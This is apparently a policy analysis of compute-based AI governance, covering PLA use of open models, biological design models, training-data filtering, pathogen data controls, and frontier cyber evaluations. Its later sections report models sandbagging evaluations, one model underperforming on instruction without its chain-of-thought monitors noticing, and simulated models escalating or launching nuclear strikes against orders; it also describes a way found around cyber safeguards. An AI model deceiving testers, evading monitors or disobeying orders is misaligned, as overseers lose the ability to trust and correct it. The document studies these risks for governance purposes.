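- A system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison, also with a DeepSeek model (August 2025).
- A cyber training range that connects to DeepSeek and other large models and includes "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" (March 2025).
- A DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

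The PLA also asks for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, a unit seeking supercomputer time required a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to study how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A July 2025 request sought a server with Nvidia's H20 chips for simulations.

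Nvidia's Jensen Huang has claimed that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. The documents show that the PLA does want these chips. They are weaker evidence that it needs them, because an army can prefer Nvidia's chips and still manage with Huawei's, and many of the documents require domestic technology.

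The PLA's public requests for products are good evidence of what it wants to try, but limited evidence of what it can do in a war. A request does not prove that anyone delivered the product or that it worked, and the most secret projects probably do not appear in public requests. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses or how far it has adopted AI.

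### Civilian training behind military systems

The PLA's requests show that a military may train very little itself and still depend on models that civilian companies trained at great expense. The original argument doesn't account for this dependence. The table shows how long several training runs would take on the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested. The times are calculated at 40% of the chips' peak speed, except the time for Swift's controller, which is based on an upper bound for its compute.

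| Training run | Training compute | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small image detector (illustration above) | about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 2 minutes |
| Swift's racing controller | less than 10¹⁸ FLOP | less than 3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 20 years |
| A run at the SB 53 threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 500 years |

The laboratory could not have trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 on the chips it requested, but it did not need to, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. Sixteen H100s are enough to run a model with 70 billion weights or adapt it to a new task. Counting only the compute the PLA uses would make its needs look very small, because the count would leave out the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3's final training run.

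McFaul and Bresnick conclude that chip restrictions that slow China's civilian AI companies will also hamper its military. This is plausible for systems built on language models, since civilian companies develop China's best language models. But the effect is indirect and slow. The PLA keeps every model it has already downloaded, and the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones. For translating documents or comparing images, a model six months out of date may be good enough.

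Restricting the PLA's own purchases is harder still. Export controls prohibit a Chinese military laboratory from buying sixteen H100s, but they cannot reliably prevent it, because smugglers could fill so small an order. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 41,000 times that many H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The laboratory could also rent the capacity abroad, since the American rule on renting requires no licence for so few chips.

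DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the thresholds in EU law (10²⁵) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶). A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have permitted the model on which the PLA has based several of its plans. Because military systems depend on civilian training runs, chip controls have more influence over them than Gupta and Reddie's examples suggest, but a threshold set at the level of the very largest models would still miss models like DeepSeek-V3.

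The American military also depends on civilian models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy abilities from the public frontier models that the Pentagon's systems rely on, so they don't need to break into the systems themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that military reuse of commercial models makes controls on the spread of AI infeasible. That conclusion is too strong for models whose weights a company keeps private, since the company can still refuse customers, but it is much more convincing for models whose weights anyone can download.

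Companies' models can also help build systems that contain no language model. GovAI recommends that American developers watch for adversaries who use AI coding assistants to develop drones. If a frontier model writes the software that trains a tiny flight controller, training the controller will take very little compute, but the army will still have depended on the very large training run that produced the frontier model.

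### A compute limit for armies alone

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest almost the opposite of Gupta and Reddie's view. In their machine-learning conference paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they propose that compute may track specific risks better in military uses than in AI generally. If so, rival states could agree to limit and monitor the compute they use for military AI without restricting civilian research.

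They present this as a hypothesis and offer no measurements to support it. To test it, they want researchers to study how the amount of compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The effect could well differ between these uses. More compute may produce a better strategic planner, because planners often rely on language models, whose general abilities improve with scale. The same may not be true of flight, since Swift reached the level of human champions with a trivial amount of compute.

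Even if the hypothesis is correct, a limit on military training alone would miss DeepSeek-V3, because a civilian company trained it. To cover such models, governments would have to limit civilian developers too, which would remove the proposal's main advantage. They could instead limit the compute armies use to run models, but inspectors would need access to military computers. Fujimoto and Benz themselves point out that decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal verification system for biological weapons. They expect military AI to be harder to verify, because software is easy to hide and military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

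### From battlefield harm to catastrophe

An AI weapon can kill many people and change the course of a war without causing a worse catastrophe than earlier weapons did. The Carnegie Endowment reports that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Evidence that small models are useful in battle therefore does not show that they could cause mass harm on a new scale. Harm on that scale would require something more, such as a huge drone swarm, an escalation between major powers, a failure of nuclear command or a cyberattack on essential services.

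Drone swarms best support the argument. An attacker who sent tens of thousands of autonomous drones into a city could kill a very large number of people, and small models can already recognise objects and steer. GovAI doubts that these models are reliable, but reliability matters less here than on a battlefield. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible does not need the careful decisions that an army needs from its drones to spare civilians and its own soldiers.

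Such an attack would need a great many drones and explosives, which would be much harder to obtain than the models. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, RAND's Sytsma (2026) argues similarly about AI in general. He says that export controls can buy time but may not contain AI permanently, and that in the long run governments should pay less attention to the models than to whatever turns them into harm. For swarms, that means factories, explosives, sensors and defences against drones. A state could assemble these far more easily than a terrorist group could.

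Language models could affect whether a crisis escalates if leaders ask them for advice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five publicly available models played the leaders of imaginary countries. They could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, twelve newer models behaved similarly. Some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

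These were simulations, and a human leader might ignore such advice. But they show that this kind of escalation, which depends on general-purpose models, does not necessarily require frontier ones. One of the five models in the first experiment was Meta's Llama-2-Chat, which took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the SB 53 threshold. A limit on compute could even leave leaders with worse advisers if more capable models gave better advice, although the study of newer models gives little reason to expect that they would.

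Machines can contribute to a nuclear crisis without modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles because its satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm and did not follow the procedure for passing it on. A small model that classifies sensor data could make the same kind of error. The danger would depend mostly on whether an officer could still overrule the model, which a limit on chips does not affect.

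Small models that work well might also undermine nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack partly by keeping enough weapons hidden to retaliate. If better image and sonar analysis allowed a rival to find its submarines or mobile launchers, the state might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis. McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA is experimenting with AI to improve its awareness of activity at sea and its capabilities in space. It is unknown whether any country can reliably find hidden nuclear forces this way. Doing so would require excellent sensors and a lot of data, but perhaps only modest training compute.

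Large language models used as advisers in nuclear command pose a different danger. The United States plans to connect its nuclear command systems to a wider network that uses AI to organise and analyse information for commanders. Fujimoto and Benz worry that an advanced model could appear to follow the rules while steering its users towards a strike. This scenario is hypothetical, and it concerns frontier models much more than small ones because the model would have to be able to deceive trained officers.

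Cyberattack is the military use that most clearly relies on frontier models. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the order followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them. The government cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

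No tiny specialised model has shown comparable ability at finding and exploiting flaws across many kinds of software. Limits on chips could therefore delay a military that wants to develop this capability itself or is waiting for a civilian company in its country to do so. But the PLA's plan for a cyber range with DeepSeek suggests the PLA will use whatever open-weight model is available, even one some months behind the American frontier.

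## Biological and chemical models that need little compute

Outside the military, biological and chemical dangers are the hardest to prevent by limiting chips. A pathogen or a poison could kill a great many people, and the AI models that help researchers design molecules need little compute. AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model that helps scientists develop medicines, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A model of similar size, trained on different data, might help someone find a new poison or make a virus more contagious.

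In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that an AI model they used to search for medicines could also propose thousands of toxic molecules within hours, including some known chemical weapons. They made none of the molecules and relied on the model's predictions. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can suggest poisons, but it did not test how hard it would be to produce or use one.

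### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Sastry and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to the potential use of such models to design biological weapons. No biological model that existed at the time would have reached the general threshold.

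Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which learns patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it in 2023 with about 6 × 10²³ operations. Over a dozen other models came within a factor of ten of the threshold.

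The rule's threshold was too high to cover AlphaFold 2, the best-known biological model. The word "primarily" in the order also left a gap. In Epoch AI's example, the developer of a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations could add all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases to the training data and still not have to report the model, because most of the data would be ordinary text. President Trump revoked the order before anyone could learn much from how it worked.

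### The largest biological models

Evo 2, which learns from the DNA of all kinds of organisms, was the largest fully open biological model when its developers released it in February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. It has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Six operations per weight per letter gives:

6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is approximate because the formula is for transformers and Evo 2 has a different design. NVIDIA reports that the developers used 2,048 H100s, which could perform that many operations in about a month at 40% utilisation.

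| Model | Year | Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | less than 10²³ FLOP | fewer than 30 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 175 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 640 |
| A general model at the SB 53 threshold | – | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 29,000 |

Even Evo 2 is well below the thresholds in EU law (10²⁵) and California's SB 53. A Chinese company could also train a model of its size abroad, since the November 2026 rule on renting lets a foreign data centre supply the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence.

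Models released since then do not seem to be much larger. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a 2026 database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a small part of the database has estimates of training compute, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs.

Growth in the compute used to train biological models has also slowed. In early 2024 Epoch AI calculated that this compute had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that most of this rapid growth came between 2017 and 2021. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose training had ended about 20 months earlier.

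The slowdown is not necessarily reassuring, because Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. It suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities that people could misuse. If so, limiting chips would do little to hold back dangerous models, and counting training operations would do little to identify them, since two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in what they know about viruses.

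A compute threshold low enough to cover these models would mainly affect universities, which produce most of them. Frontier companies test their language models against defined levels of biological risk, but only 1.4% of the other models in the database have a documented safeguard against misuse. Developers publish the weights of about 23% of all the models, and anyone can retrain those for a new purpose.

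### From a design to an attack

A model outputs only a sequence or a chemical structure. To turn it into a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and people with laboratory skills, and then has to test whether the product does what the model predicted. Companies that make DNA to order already flag sensitive requests for human review, so an attacker may also have to evade their checks.

These obstacles matter more for chemical weapons than for biological ones. An attacker using a poison has to make and spread enough of it to reach every victim, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a single release could start a pandemic. A small team could therefore more plausibly cause mass casualties with a pathogen, provided the team can make one.

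AI could help with laboratory work as well as design, but the laboratory help would come mostly from general language models. Specialised tools such as Evo 2 are useful to people who already know what to ask and how to test the answer. A beginner would get more from a language model that can explain a procedure and suggest what went wrong. The best language models take far more compute to train than the specialised tools, so chip limits could delay some of the help available to beginners but would do little to delay a trained biologist who needs only the specialised tool.

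### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what language models do for beginners. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, with goals but no instructions. Together, the tasks model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off.

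Four people with language models (5.2%) succeeded in all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). More of the group with language models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

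The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. However, the researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The result is reassuring about beginners in mid-2025, but the evidence is weak even for them. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval on the main measure runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

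The trial does not show how much models released in 2026 could help a beginner. Participants often got wrong answers when they asked the 2025 models to analyse genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. People are also becoming better at using language models. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

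The trial also does not show what experts could do. Experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, which many novices could not, but they need less help. The trial did not test specialised biological models, so it provides no evidence on whether a low-compute design tool would help a skilled team.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they performed the steps as separate, partly simplified tasks. Laboratory skill is a real obstacle, but 9 of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, which shows that some determined beginners can acquire part of that skill.

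### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If neither restricting chips nor the need for laboratory skill reliably prevents misuse, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability, usually by filtering the relevant material out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Filtering works in principle for small models as well as large ones.

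In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the method on language models by training several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first searched every document for terms taken from papers on biology that people could misuse. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

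The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the stricter form of the test, filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the weights might, by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics. The models still contained much less knowledge of those topics than unfiltered ones. Safeguards that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to refuse, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

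O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. By the usual formula, the retraining took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute originally used to train the model. Anyone able to do this much could probably do more, and no realistic chip limit would stop them. The researchers think good data would be harder to get than compute. They say the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and these are much less dangerous than the material an attacker would want.

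Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information. This weakness is less serious when the information is easy to find, because the user could simply read it, and more serious if a capable model can combine scattered facts or apply them to a problem the user could not solve.

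The experiment used modest models and tested factual recall, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work on a frontier model that can work out missing knowledge by reasoning. The evidence is less encouraging for specialised models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that filtering out viral data weakens protein models on viral tasks, but that retraining them on the removed data restores their performance and takes little compute. They conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

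### Controlling the most dangerous data

Filtering training data protects only the model of the developer who does it, because other developers can still train on the data if they remain public. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, have worked out a scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels:

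| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
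| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. The operators could also forbid researchers from removing the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data.

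An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. A related proposal in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (February 2026), would also restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead control access to the models. It sorts them by risk and explains how developers can verify that a user is legitimate.

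Data controls suit biology better than drones. Armies can collect flight data themselves, but experiments on dangerous viruses require expensive laboratories and trained staff, so a government could regulate a limited number of data producers, as it can with chipmakers. The controls would also restrict only a small share of biological data. Viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and most of those entries do not come from dangerous pathogens.

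The scheme depends on models needing experimental results, such as measurements of how a mutation changes a virus, to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this but acknowledge they have not proved it. Some models already predict the fitness of viruses from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, most of which are already public, restricting new experimental data will achieve much less.

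### The cost to research

The same data help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, so every restriction also hinders that work. The American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and researchers complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. Secure computing environments are expensive, particularly if they have enough chips to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

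Filtering dangerous material out of training data can also remove useful research, and how much it removes depends heavily on how narrowly officials define "dangerous". In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three increasingly strict filters to a large collection of papers on coronaviruses. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the collection and the broadest removed 70.40%. A model trained on what the broadest filter left would be of little use for studying COVID-19.

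Delays in getting data would do the most harm during a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposals, considers how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But officials would first have to recognise the outbreak and act, and scientists need the data most before anyone is sure how serious it is.

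Better-organised data might offset some of the burden of restricting access. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems, and proposes managed access partly to fix this. If a controlled database were also complete and consistently labelled, approved researchers might work faster than they do now.

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to new data, because nobody can recall files that people around the world have already copied. Their scheme could slow the development of future biological models but would not weaken existing ones. It would also need every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules, since developers anywhere can use a dataset published in one country.

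## Defining and measuring dangerous capabilities

Controls on pathogen data restrict one input to one dangerous capability. A government could instead restrict dangerous capabilities directly. The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. People can define a dangerous capability precisely enough to tell which models have it.
2. Tests can detect the capability before it causes harm.
3. Developers can stop or change their work in response to the tests.

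Researchers have workable definitions of dangerous cyberattack capabilities and can often show that a model has one. Showing that a model lacks one is much harder, and a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

### Three definitions and a hard case

A model that finds flaws in software is a hard case for any definition, because it is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

Most definitions of dangerous capabilities in use come from developers' capability thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines such a threshold as a level of capability together with the safeguards adequate for it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may continue once those safeguards are in place. The survey calls a capability a "red line" only if it would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

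OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which a model can meet in either of two ways:

- It can find flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working zero-day exploits for them without human help. A zero-day exploit is a program that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

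A model that is good enough at finding flaws crosses this threshold even if only defenders use it. Who uses it affects only what OpenAI does next, such as giving security teams more access than other customers. This division is sensible, but OpenAI itself has to judge what terms like "many" and "well-protected" mean.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) starts from possible harms and proposes thresholds for eight kinds of "intolerable risk", from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and mass unemployment. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons is crossed when a model helps an attacker substantially more than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. One threshold for cyberattacks is crossed when a model has enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks,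 and another when attackers' methods change faster than defences are developed.

A flaw-finding model could help with a sophisticated attack long before it could carry one out alone, so it would cross the expertise threshold much earlier than OpenAI's. Whether the model outpaces defences is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure that by testing the model alone, because it also depends on the defenders. The same model could be tolerable where companies repair flaws within days but intolerable where they take months. Raman and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds low because estimates of risk are so uncertain, and they accept that crossing one may call for more precautions rather than an immediate halt.

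Gupta and Reddie define the weaponisation of AI, and their definition also covers small military systems. An AI system counts as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it, or if it has the immediate capability, to do any of the following:

- cause physical, digital or psychological harm
- create an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, such as letting a small force neutralise a larger one
- materially help with either, by reducing the skill, time or resources needed

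One proposed definition counts an AI system as dangerous if it has a harmful capability, such as generating zero-day exploits, whatever its developer intended. To protect ordinary research, the definition excludes systems that would need substantial retraining to do harm. For example, a crop-monitoring model does not count just because somebody could retrain it to recognise tanks.

Under this definition, the flaw-finding model is weaponised even when a company uses it only to repair its own software. Military logistics software might be too, if it gave one side a large enough advantage. Banning everything the definition covers would therefore ban useful defensive tools. The definition works better as a guide to which systems to test, and it includes the small target-recognition models that compute thresholds miss.

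None of these definitions specifies how much capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest first deciding how much risk is acceptable. A regulator might prohibit models that raise the probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would then trace how the damage could happen and estimate which capability would push the risk over the limit. Because estimates of AI risk are less reliable than estimates of aviation risk, Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits to inform capability thresholds, not to replace them.

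### How a cyber evaluation works

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It began with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) describes a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

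These tasks test skills separately, while a real attack combines dozens of steps. The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives further details of one range, called The Last Ones. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Specialists build a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. To steal data from a protected database, the attacker must complete 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.
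2. Testers connect the model to a program that lets it alternate between reasoning and running commands, with standard hacking tools. They give it access to the network and tell it to attack.
3. They set a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of the attempt grows too long for the model to read, the software condenses it.
4. They repeat the attempt, ten times for Mythos Preview, and record how many steps the model completes each time.
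5. They compare the results with those of other models and consider how the range differs from a real network.

Months later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. It also reported on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
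|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The rise from three successes to six could therefore be chance, and the newer version's success in Cooling Tower is better evidence that it improved.

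An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The ranges have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so an attacker would probably get fewer chances. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks to which it already has access, but cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. These ranges therefore could not show that a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns well-protected systems.

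Gupta and Reddie want a public body to run such tests on small systems as well. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A military test might measure how well a model recognises targets when its sensors are damaged. In a chemical test, a model would have to design a new toxic molecule, since a model that can describe a nerve agent may be unable to design one. If a test showed that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for a dangerous task, the government would have to update its chip controls. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck and that developers could tune their models to the tests.

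### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had them.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

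Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control. These tests are much closer to the threshold's wording than a range without defenders is. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously.

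In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular tested the models on current, real-world software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%.

The threshold changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra but did not prevent its release. The company delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards, and released the model on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities reserved for selected testers. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal alone would not stop a persistent attacker, so OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse.

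OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided which safeguards were enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was also rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds. The 166 experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate risks. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra delayed its own product, which is some evidence of good faith, but a company with less money or a closer competitor might decide differently.

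Some sceptics doubt that such capabilities are as dangerous as developers claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, even though the model performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm, but it is weak evidence that the capability is harmless, because rare disasters may not occur within a few months and safeguards may have prevented some misuse.

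### Abilities that a test misses

A model may be able to do more than it does under the conditions of a particular test. To compare models over time, the AI Security Institute limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of isolated tasks. It acknowledges that this understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. In the cyber ranges, models' performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

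A failed test can also mislead for other reasons. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the Cooling Tower range. The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, and the newer version later completed the range. Even ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

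Testers can reduce the problem by giving a model better tools, more tokens and additional training on the task. But Raman and colleagues point out that this training may not bring out a hidden ability if the examples are poor or the model resists. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that builds a working exploit clearly has the ability to do so, but if it fails, another team with more time might still get it to succeed.

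Tests can miss abilities, which matters most under a rule that lets developers proceed when tests find nothing. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety by setting the threshold several levels below the capability they want to prevent, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. A larger margin protects better against missed abilities but restricts more harmless models.

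### Models that recognise or evade a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test, or it might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Raman and colleagues cite experiments in which models sandbagged. They propose a separate threshold for a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its testers about its capabilities or safety. This threshold makes sense because every other threshold depends on test results that deception could distort, but it is hard to apply because testers can only count the deceptions they notice.

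OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model did so without its monitors detecting it. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking sentences.

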